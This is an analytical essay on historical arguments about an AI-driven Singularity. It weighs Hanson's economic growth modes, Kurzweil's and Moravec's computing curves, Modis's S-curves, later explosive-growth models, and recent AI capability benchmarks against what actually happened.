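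The date of 2150 comes from the ratio s/i, which has to reach 100 per cent. Hanson put it at 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. At that pace, about 0.2 points a year, it would rise the remaining 32 points in 160 years. But the 1825 figure uses data from only seven countries, and Hanson calculated all three ratios from growth rates rather than observing them, so the forecast extrapolates past growth, expressed as a ratio.

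The trend has not continued. World population now grows by about 0.9 per cent a year. Even if consumption per person still grows by 2 per cent, the ratio from Hanson's equations is 58 per cent, below its 1995 level, so the trend no longer supports the date of 2150. The conditions are more useful than the date because an enthusiast can use them to work out what a new technology would have to do.

### Faster growth and faster processors

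In September Hanson used the history of economic growth to argue against Vinge. He pointed out that growth had sped up over a hundred thousand years without faster brains, and that computers had then sped up without much faster growth. These facts do not have equal weight. The first shows that faster processors are not necessary for faster growth, but it does not show that they would be useless. Finney replied that powerful computers might still make a difference alongside the many other influences on growth.

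The record of the computer age looks more damaging to Vinge, but Yudkowsky replied to Hanson and Finney that processors were not yet intelligent, so their speed made no difference. Once they were intelligent, he thought progress would "obviously" be proportional to their speed, all else being equal. He said this would hold only if problem-solving was the main bottleneck or the tools for changing the physical world worked just as fast. Hanson's June paper is largely about reasons to doubt that condition.

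Yudkowsky also rejected Finney's comparison of total computer power with total brainpower. He argued that a single mind with the power of ten brains might be able to develop fast ways of building things while machines still did only a trivial share of the world's thinking. If he was right, people could not use growth statistics to foresee a takeoff or to argue beforehand that one was likely.

Hanson had granted Finney a doubling time of two years for the sake of argument. Even that would mean growth about seven times as fast as the economy's at the time, which is a large change for a critic to consider.

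### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson's other line of thought was purely historical. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times in 2000), Hanson looked for a pattern in world product over two million years. Nobody recorded world product for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones.

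Earlier researchers had fitted hyperbolic curves to data on long-run growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. As that date approaches, the population is a little over eight billion and its growth is slowing. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit to world economic output reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10 per cent. He got the error below 2 per cent by treating history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate.

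| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 | more than 9.2 so far |

In Hanson's model, the world economy was still moving from the farming growth rate to the industrial one and had not yet reached industry's doubling time of 6.3 years. Industry would contribute more than the older economy only from 2020. The model combines two modes, x and y, as (x^c + y^c)^(1/c), where a large c makes the switch sudden and a c near zero makes it gradual. Hanson's fit gave a c of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He attributed the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land, while farming and industry helped each other.

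He suggested that a new growth mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A fast-growing activity could then exist on a small scale for a long time before it affected total output. Scientific journals, for example, had doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double.

Hanson then assumed that the next jump would resemble the earlier ones. If the economy sped up by the same factor as in one of the three jumps in the table, it would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The date was less clear. Growth during the hunting and farming modes implied that the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, while the comparison with brain growth gave 2072. A different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. In one illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy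 has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

### How much the record can support

Hanson called the estimate in weeks "remarkably precise", but most of the precision comes from his choice of formula. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 for his preferred model. The plain sum gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. Two models that fit the past almost equally well therefore give next doubling times ranging from about a week to four years.

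The human economy has also changed modes only twice. The third jump in Hanson's series compares brain size with world product, which he admitted were not directly comparable. He had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, so the steady growth of the hunting mode is largely an assumption. Holtz objects in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* that two transitions cannot establish a law about when such transitions happen or how large they are. The researcher Ege Erdil replied to him that nobody can simply assume the present growth rate will last, either. Both points seem right. The two past transitions are a good reason to take the possibility of another seriously, but they don't tell us much about when it would happen.

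*A note on historical economic growth* says that the speed of growth since the Industrial Revolution could come from either a new growth mode or continuous acceleration. Hanson's forecast depends on distinct modes, because continuous acceleration would give him no jumps to project forward.

He has looked for evidence that could distinguish his account from its rivals. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he takes the model to predict that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established about 5,000 years ago. Other writers had proposed a revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, and he cites archaeological work that found no such break. The result is encouraging for him, but the version he published in 2000 had a sharp transition to farming, so the evidence supports a revised version of his model.

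Hanson tried a stricter test of his models by forecasting twentieth-century growth using only figures up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that world product would grow 22-fold, but it grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials, which he liked less, did much better, predicting 35-fold growth.

The years since 2000 provide another test. The preferred model puts growth at the midpoint of a transition halfway between the old rate and the new one, or about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020. World output has grown by roughly 3 to 3.5 per cent a year since 2000, with no sign of approaching a doubling time of six years. If the industrial doubling time is about 21 years, jumps of the same size lead to doubling times of one to two months in the next mode, instead of two weeks. The forecast is still extraordinary if another jump of that size happens, but the growth record does not show whether it will.

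### From critic to reluctant Singularitarian

By late September 1998, Hanson was no longer simply a sceptic. In a message about the trendline argument, he wrote that he had never said the Singularity would not happen, only that its supporters had not made a clear case for it. He considered his own growth trend the best case he had heard for something like a Singularity and gave it "substantial credence", though he thought it left much uncertain.

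Finney found the trend hard to believe without a reason for the jumps. Hanson's best suggestion was that growth was limited by how fast the working population could grow. Uploads or AIs would remove this limit, since people could make them as fast as they could build hardware. Growth would then depend on how quickly each worker became more productive, perhaps as fast as computers improved. This mechanism is plausible, but it implies a doubling time of a year or two and doesn't explain one of two weeks.

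Another participant, Max Rasmussen, thought ordinary education might raise production between ten and a hundred times, because good programmers were ten times as productive as poor ones and billions of people could be far better educated. Hanson replied that he was asking what could greatly change the growth *rate*. Nobody knew how to make people learn much faster, he said, whereas the number of workers might one day grow very quickly. Even a hundredfold gain is fewer than seven doublings, or about a century of growth at the rate of one doubling every 15 years, and growth could return to normal afterwards.

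In March 2000, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that his revised paper "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. He had made most of the economic case against a runaway, yet he now expected the economy to double in weeks. The two positions are compatible because in 1998 he had doubted that one machine could outrun everybody else by improving itself, while the growth modes describe a whole economy speeding up together.

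Hanson's confidence fell over the following months. In the paper's March summary, he wrote that "we should expect" the new mode within a century. In April he wrote that it was "likely", and called this a "fantastic and radical prediction". In the December 2000 version, he shortened the doubling time from weeks to days, but claimed only that history "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear. This last wording fits the evidence best. *Uncharted Waters*, a critical essay, quotes his remark that the idea of a new mode seemed "crazy" and was hard to take seriously without some account of how it could be possible.

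Finney (2004) noticed the tension between the two papers. In *Robin Hanson*, a message to the Extropians' later list, he asked how uploads or anything else could push the economy into a new mode if, as Hanson had argued, it takes so long to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer.

### The 2008 restatement

Hanson in effect answered this in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), where he repeated that improving one small sector, even with radical nanotechnology, would not be enough. Human labour was different because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and nearly every activity needs people. Machines that could do most mental work would therefore relieve the most widespread shortage in the economy.

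He gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. People can build a machine much faster than they can raise and educate a worker, which he thought could double or quadruple growth by itself. The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would fall just as fast. Faster growth would also increase the use of computers and spending on their development, which should make them improve even faster. None of these reasons requires the machines to be more intelligent than people or to redesign themselves.

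This largely reconciles the papers, although a bottleneck remains. If wages are two-thirds of costs and labour becomes free, total costs fall by two-thirds, but only once. Growth stays fast only if the new workers can also keep multiplying the machines, buildings and energy supplies that make up the remaining costs.

In the article, Hanson now compared farming with the observed industrial doubling time of 15 years, which made the Industrial Revolution a 60-fold speedup. He wrote that another jump of between 60- and 250-fold would make the economy double in "a week to a month". But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range fits the older model, in which industrial growth was still speeding up towards a doubling time of six years. His date of around 2075, by which he expected the industrial era to match the 16 doublings of brain growth,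 also fits the older model. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until nearly 2100.

Hanson thought uploading was the most likely route. In a post on Econlib (2008), the economist Arnold Kling doubted that it could work, because a brain depends on the body's experience. He thought an upload that had never lived in his body while he learned to catch a baseball could not make that body catch one. Readers replied that a copy of his brain would include what he had learned. The disagreement affects when Hanson's machines might arrive more than what they would do to growth, since any machine able to do most mental work would be enough. Another reader asked what it could mean for the economy to double in a month. Kling answered that it would produce twice as much real output each month as the month before, which was ridiculously fast by modern standards, as modern growth would have been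 by the standards of 1500.

### Growth with the same brains

Yudkowsky told Hanson in September 1998 that he did not "know or care about" very rapid economic growth. He expected something more specific, a superintelligence with a billion times a person's raw thinking power. He had already credited the progress of computer hardware to "constant, unenhanced minds", and that description also applies to economic growth since the start of farming. If people with much the same brains produced all of that growth, it may be a poor guide to what better brains would do. Whether historical comparisons deserve any weight is a wider question, but this objection can be tested against the historical record.

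Human brains have changed little since people began to farm, so past growth rates cannot set a ceiling for an economy run by better minds. Yet growth sped up enormously twice in that time. Denser populations, organised science or something else may have caused those accelerations, but better brains did not. Anyone who argues that better minds will be the main driver of future growth has to explain why the two largest known accelerations happened without them.

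The hunting era is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because the brains of human ancestors grew a great deal over those two million years. On Hanson's figures, the population still took more than 200,000 years to double, so better brains did not quickly produce fast growth. They may have needed large populations and accumulated knowledge before they could have much effect, and natural selection improved them very slowly. A new AI would start with human knowledge and might change much faster, so the hunting era is only modest evidence against greater intelligence quickly speeding up growth.

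The first jump in Hanson's table, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, counts in Yudkowsky's favour because it followed the appearance of a new kind of mind. It was about as large as the later jumps, though it mixes different quantities. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky disputed which transitions belonged on the list. If only new kinds of mind count, farming and industry are excluded, leaving a single badly measured case.

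The objection is weakest against the 2008 article, because Hanson's new growth mode comes from having many more ordinary minds and does not depend on enhanced ones. The historical record does include large increases in the number of ordinary minds.

### Later models of explosive growth

Economists and other researchers have since tried to explain the acceleration. A common explanation is that more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history more output fed more people, so growth kept speeding up. This feedback loop weakened around 1900, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children and extra output no longer led to a matching rise in population. AI might restore the loop, because an economy could turn output directly into more artificial workers.

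In 2020, David Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world product since 10,000 BC. He described it in *Modeling the human trajectory*, from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He credited Hanson as the first to study economic output over such a long span, but his model used continuous acceleration with random shocks instead of Hanson's separate growth modes. The median year in which the model has world product becoming infinite is 2047. Roodman did not treat this as a literal forecast, and when he added limited natural resources to the model, world product collapsed after its rapid growth instead of becoming infinite. The model also fits the steady growth of the past century badly. Roodman noted that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody could be sure whether the present one would.

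The following year, Tom Davidson examined the effect of AI more directly in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* He defined explosive growth as a rise in world product of more than 30 per cent a year. He found that standard growth models typically predict it if capital can replace labour very effectively. More capital then produces more output, which people can invest in more capital without waiting for the human population to grow. He also argued that people who distrust all detailed explanations of growth should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much before.

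His threshold is much lower than Hanson's forecast. At 30 per cent a year, the economy would double about every two years and eight months, growing about ten times as fast as it has recently. That would transform the world within a generation, but it is compatible with a soft takeoff. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow more than 60-million-fold in a year.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion about AI that could replace human labour across the economy. They thought explosive growth was plausible, but that high confidence in it was not justified. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that both their result and Davidson's depend on a "knife edge". Once machines replace all labour, output depends only on inputs that people can accumulate, and a simplified version is

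Y = B·K^α

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and other capital, B is a constant, and α measures how much output rises when capital does. Here α plays the same part as the exponent in Sandberg's growth equation, so growth is exponential only if α is exactly 1, and eventually dies away if it is even slightly lower.

The objection is right about the distant future, but α has to be well below 1 to prevent a very large economic change. With a constant savings rate and no wear on the capital, the growth rate of K is proportional to K^(α−1). The table shows how far an initial growth rate of 30 per cent a year has changed after capital has grown a thousandfold.

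| α | Growth rate after a thousandfold rise in capital |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 42% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 4% |

With α at 0.95, growth is slowing, but the economy is still expanding several times as fast as it does today. The size of α therefore matters much more than whether it equals 1. Its value depends mainly on the share of income that goes to land, minerals and other inputs that machines cannot multiply. If that share is 5 to 10 per cent and stays there as machines become abundant, α is between 0.9 and 0.95. But the share could rise if other inputs cannot easily replace these. Land, energy or raw materials would then take a growing share of income and slow the rest of the economy, as the slowest-improving input does in Hanson's paper of June 1998.

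## Extrapolating curves of technological progress

Hanson looked for jumps in the growth record of the whole economy. Other writers plotted the progress of single technologies, especially computers, and saw smooth acceleration. They thought machines would pass human intelligence without any sudden event, because the acceleration had begun long ago and people could predict its course by extending the curve. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec developed this view in the most detail.

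### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects about a million edges or movements ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching all of it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

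Moravec's estimate depends heavily on scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would make his estimate a hundred times smaller. Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons and got 20 quadrillion calculations a second, 200 times more than Moravec. The highest of these figures is 20,000 times the lowest, a difference of about 14 doublings. If computers double in power every year, the uncertainty is about 14 years. If they double every two years, it is nearly 30.

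Moravec found that the computing power a fixed sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, a $1,000 machine would match the brain in the 2020s. He did not expect physical limits to interfere soon. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, engineers had warned that chips were nearing their limits, but progress then sped up.

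### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, proposed that technological progress accelerates because each stage of technology provides better tools for building the next, and because success attracts more money. He regarded this as a continuation of biological evolution, which had also accelerated.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, covering five kinds of hardware from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each kind follows an S-curve, but he argued that a new kind had always taken over as the old one levelled off, so the overall curve kept rising. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth.

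He fitted this formula to the machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table shows what it implies.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.00006 | 3.6 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 50 quadrillion | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Kurzweil expected the Singularity in 2045, although nothing special happens to this curve that year. He thought machines would match people by 2029, and allowed the years after that for nanotechnology, biotechnology and other trends to mature. He kept both dates in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

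A graphics card that sold for about $1,000 in 2025 does roughly 50 trillion to 2 quadrillion calculations a second, depending on the precision required. That range includes Moravec's 100 trillion, so his hardware forecast was about right. Kurzweil's formula gave a figure 25 to 1,000 times too high. If his figure for 2000 is right, computing power has since doubled every 15 to 21 months on average, compared with the one year he reported in 2001, so the doubling time stopped shrinking.

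We can't learn much about intelligence from either forecast. Kurzweil said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected much of the software to come from copying the design of the brain. Developers instead trained the AI systems of the 2020s mostly on human writing, using thousands of chips at once.

Kurzweil also thought the overall rate of technical progress doubled every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. A constant ten-year doubling gives about 15,000, and the rest comes from his assumption that the doubling time shrinks. According to a discussion on Econlib (2005), if productivity growth doubled along with innovation, it would rise from 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 per cent in the next decade and 14 per cent in the one after. American productivity growth has since averaged about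 2 per cent or less. Kurzweil could answer that innovation takes time to raise productivity, but two decades is long enough for his rate of progress to double twice.

### A wall or a surge

Kurzweil's simplest model of computing power and knowledge produces only ordinary exponential growth, so he added spending on computers to explain the shrinking doubling time:

V = a·W

W′ = b·N·V

Here V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending, and a and b are constants. Spending grows exponentially at rate r, so N = e^(rt). Knowledge then grows at a percentage rate of a·b·e^(rt), which itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil made a mistake in solving these equations, so his printed formula has a percentage rate that rises only linearly, but his assumptions do give the double exponential he wanted. Such growth is very fast but still finite on every date.

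Moravec thought the first equation was too pessimistic. In a February 1999 e-mail, which Kurzweil quotes in his exchange with More, he pointed out that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. An algorithm that halves the work and a chip that doubles the speed together give a fourfold gain. Computing power would then be e^W, and if W grows in proportion to computing power, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Both men agreed that this went too far, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But Kurzweil then found that his own assumption also led to infinity if spending rose in proportion to knowledge, since total computing power would be proportional to W².

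He concluded that a rather subtle difference in assumptions determined whether the Singularity would be a "wall" or a "surge". That is a large concession from someone arguing for a smooth curve. Nobody had measured how much each new piece of knowledge added to computing power, and the graph of past machines could not show which assumption was right.

More found the trend analysis persuasive but distrusted arguments that something was inevitable by a given date. He also thought programming tools had improved slowly. Kurzweil agreed that software lagged behind hardware, and estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years while hardware doubled every year. At those rates, 24 years would make hardware nearly 17 million times better and programmers 16 times more productive. If progress needs both, the slower gains in programming could limit it.

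Kurzweil told More that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the underlying trends. This view annoyed people who wanted to affect the outcome. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil was interested only in predicting the Singularity and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

### Attention to whatever is about to peak

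Three years before Kurzweil's essay, Chislenko gave a reason to distrust all such graphs. People had first tracked population, which followed a hyperbolic curve. When its growth slowed, they plotted energy use, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally paid most attention to whatever was about to peak, because it was growing fastest then, and this made all of history look like preparation for that one quantity. As an example of such extrapolation, he recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

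A striking curve is a biased sample because people pick it out for its fast growth, and fast growth often ends. Vinge accepted this but thought computing was a special case, because powerful computers are plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence in a way that does not depend on the present excitement. He was right that this connection is a reason to watch computers, but it does not guarantee that their growth will last.

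Sandberg used population growth to show how a curve can change. Parents had fewer children once more children survived and pensions replaced them as support in old age, so growth slowed without a shortage of food or land. He thought something similar could happen to Moore's law. If the next kind of chip came ten years late, the industry might lower its expectations or turn to many processors working in parallel. Chip makers did turn to parallel processors in the 2000s, when single processors stopped getting much faster.

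McCluskey thought the idea of the Singularity helped move people from a straight-line view of the future to an S-shaped one, but he worried that the word encouraged those with apocalyptic tendencies to imagine a vertical jump. Broderick called the event "the Spike" because an exponential curve looks like one on a graph, but he expected the steep part to come only later.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

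The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which growth is proportional to both the amount reached and the amount left before the ceiling. If g is the matching exponential and M the ceiling, the logistic is M·g/(M + g). While g is small compared with M, the logistic is almost equal to g.

In this example, all three quantities start at about 1 and double every two years at first.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1 million |
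|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 14 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After ten years the first two curves differ by 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. The difference is plain by year 16, but by then the S-curve is a fifth of the way to its ceiling and has little more than two doublings left. In the last column, where the ceiling is a million, even thirty years of excellent data would hardly reveal it. A good exponential fit therefore cannot rule out a nearby limit, and the fact that every curve must level off somewhere does not mean that it will do so soon.

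### Modis

The physicist Theodore Modis centred his case against Kurzweil on the claim that natural growth always follows S-curves, which he argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He considered an exponential and an S-curve clearly different once they are 15 per cent apart, which happens when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. From that point, growth can continue only about sevenfold before reaching the ceiling. His examples included American oil production, where an exponential fits the data up to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does but fits later data badly.

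The rule gives the amount of growth that remains once a curve has begun to bend, but Modis needed to apply it to curves that had not yet bent. He therefore located a "knee", the point where growth starts to seriously affect society, and assumed that it comes at around a tenth of the ceiling. However, as he said himself, an exponential has no knee, and the place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph.

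Kurzweil answered the general objection by arguing that new S-curves replace old ones, and that the limits of matter and energy are too distant to affect progress in this century. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, responded that growth slows between successive S-curves, and that these curves are part of a larger S-curve that also levels off. The longer doubling time since 2000 gives his view some support, though it could also mean that growth has settled at a steady exponential rate.

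His own forecasts did worse. He thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and that outside America and the European Union it would rise to 33 per cent within ten years and stay there for some time. More than 90 per cent of Americans and about three-quarters of the world now use the internet. He calculated that an S-curve fitted American GDP three times better than an exponential, and that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Growth has remained between 2 and 3 per cent in most years since. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise at most eightfold. The Intel chip he expected in 2012 had about 3 billion, which would put the ceiling near 25 billion, but Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor announced in 2022, has 80 billion. Estimating a limit from data that have barely begun to level off is as risky as assuming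 that growth has no limit.

Modis also tried to measure change as a whole. He combined thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe and humanity, twelve of them by other people, and fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to the gaps between turning points. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he placed the peak rate of change at about 1990. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, twenty years after his first paper, Modis compared both curves with events. The exponential curve implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve put the next milestone around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology.

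This has the form of a proper test, but someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Most of the dates are averages over clusters of events, and these clusters are easier to recognise long afterwards. Someone else might have counted the rise of deep learning in the 2010s as a milestone.

### Huebner

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005). He took 7,198 events since the fifteenth century from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. A bell-shaped curve fitted to the results peaked in 1873. He calculated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018. American patents per head peaked in 1916.

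Huebner admitted that the events varied greatly in importance and that choosing them was subjective. A bigger problem is that a bell curve has a finite total, so fitting one always produces a limit. Dividing by population also measures how inventive the average person is, while the level of technology depends on all inventions together, and his list has more of them in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. A growing population could therefore make rapid progress even as inventions per person declined. Bloom and colleagues later found a similar pattern in chips, where each researcher achieved less but the industry hired more of them.

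Patent figures no longer support Huebner's claim that innovation is slowing. Reason (2005) reported that the patent rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999. By the late 2010s Americans received about 500 patents a year per million people, well above the old peak, although changes in what people can patent make this a poor measure of invention. Huebner accepted that artificial intelligence might be one of the inventions that raised the rate again.

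### METR's task horizons and the Epoch index

The curves people now cite most often measure what AI systems can do, which removes one weakness of Moravec's and Kurzweil's graphs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time skilled people need, and most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025).

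The doubling time depends heavily on the years included. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to a month of work (167 hours) at each rate.

| Data METR fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 12 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |

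METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. The shorter doubling times in recent data could mean the curve is bending upwards, as Kurzweil's did, but the most recent period has the fewest models and gives the least certain estimate.

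METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks. It could therefore miss a sudden jump or a slowdown beyond that point. Succeeding half the time on well-defined tasks is also far from doing a job that lasts as many hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it can still measure progress after models master one of them. Its highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, and reached 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose about 16 points a year, so the rate has barely changed. But a point has no fixed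 practical value, so AI's practical effects could speed up or slow down while the index rises steadily.

Neither series shows a hard takeoff. The index changed pace once, in 2024, and then grew steadily. Even at METR's fastest doubling time, the horizon would take almost two and a half years to grow a thousandfold. But people still directed most of the research behind these curves, so the curves, like Sullivan's example of chip design, are an uncertain guide to progress without human researchers.

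## Historical analogies or models of the machine as evidence

On 17 September 1998 Hanson asked Yudkowsky which part of the past he would extrapolate from. Hanson offered ten processes in which intelligence or capability had grown: the evolution of the biosphere, recent economic growth, human and animal learning, the adaptation of companies to new conditions, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals, scientific progress, AI research, computer hardware, and the experience of particular learning programs. If Yudkowsky thought none of them relevant, Hanson wanted him to state his theory concisely and give some idea of what evidence could support it.

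Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day, "None, of course." He thought that having written a design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, freed him from having to reason by analogy. He applied the same standard to his own side, calling the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless it came from a researcher who could explain how computers would reach a given level. He wrote that nobody could have predicted Cro-Magnons by extrapolating from Neanderthals, but added that this comparison was no evidence for superintelligence either.

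He hypothesized that a mind with about five times human intelligence would very quickly develop nanotechnology and reach billions of times human intelligence. He said that understanding the reasons for believing this required technical knowledge of cognitive science and engineering. Some of his own knowledge was second-hand, since he relied on Drexler for what nanotechnology could do.

### Six factual questions

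Six days earlier Yudkowsky had explained to Hanson why he distrusted analogies. Vinge's idea was too abstract to test, he thought, until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. People could then argue about how a particular AI would behave, which was an argument about real things. Otherwise they were left with "battling analogies", which he considered basically unresolvable. He listed six subjects on which the debate could turn on facts:

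- how far and how fast computing technology would progress;
- how the abilities of a seed AI would develop;
- what technology minds beyond the human level could build;
- how neurotechnology might enhance human brains;
- what cognitive science implies about the results of enhancement;
- how human society would develop, and whether it would disrupt the other trends.

Of the subjects on Yudkowsky's list, only the first had a long record of measurements in 1998. Nobody had built a seed AI or met a superhuman engineer, so people had to argue about those subjects from models. But for the last subject, how societies react to new technology, the main evidence is how they have reacted before. Some of the historical comparisons Yudkowsky rejected six days later were therefore relevant to his own list.

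He also went too far in dismissing AI research and learning programs. These are earlier examples of the kind of machine he was discussing, and he had used one himself, EURISKO, to argue that a seed AI would get stuck at an early stage.

### Hanson asks for units

Hanson replied on 18 September that a technical argument needed more precise meanings for "rapidly", "short time" and "self-sustaining". He also didn't know what a multiple of human power meant, since machines were already vastly faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the ability to solve real problems, and that ability by the income a thinker could earn. Economic growth rates could measure when the change would happen. Hanson said Yudkowsky would have to propose other units if he rejected these.

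Income is a reasonable measure of a machine's intelligence while machines are scarce. A machine that earns as much as a thousand engineers is worth a thousand engineers to an employer. But if its owner makes a million copies, competition between them will lower the price of their work, and each copy will count as less intelligent by this measure, although the program is the same. A machine that spent all its time improving itself would earn nothing. Growth rates also fail to measure unused abilities, because an AI in a laboratory affects world product only when someone puts its abilities to use.

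Hanson's units therefore measure an AI's economic effects better than its ability. But Yudkowsky needed some unit and had none. Without one, nobody could tell whether a machine had reached five times human intelligence, or whether the rapid phase that was supposed to follow had not happened.

Hanson also asked why he could find no published, editorially reviewed analysis that made a coherent case for explosive growth, if as many technologists believed in it as Yudkowsky claimed. Good's paper had appeared in an academic series, but it gave no rates. The lack of a detailed analysis was a good reason not to defer to the technologists, but only weak evidence that they were wrong, since very few people were working on the question.

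Yudkowsky said his theory had advanced enough "to disprove, but not to prove". He listed five possibilities he could not refute, including nuclear war and a superintelligence that commits suicide or leaves the universe. These might prevent a Singularity or change what followed it, but they do not test his claim about speed. A better test would be a program that understood and rewrote its own architecture, yet gained less from each successive round of changes. His model allowed for such a stall, but he could always have answered that the program was still below the threshold. He did not say clearly which outcomes would count against him until ten years later.

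### Engelbart's tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on Overcoming Bias in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts, in which "foom" means an AI's sudden rise in ability. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its own tools and keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

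Hanson then described the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

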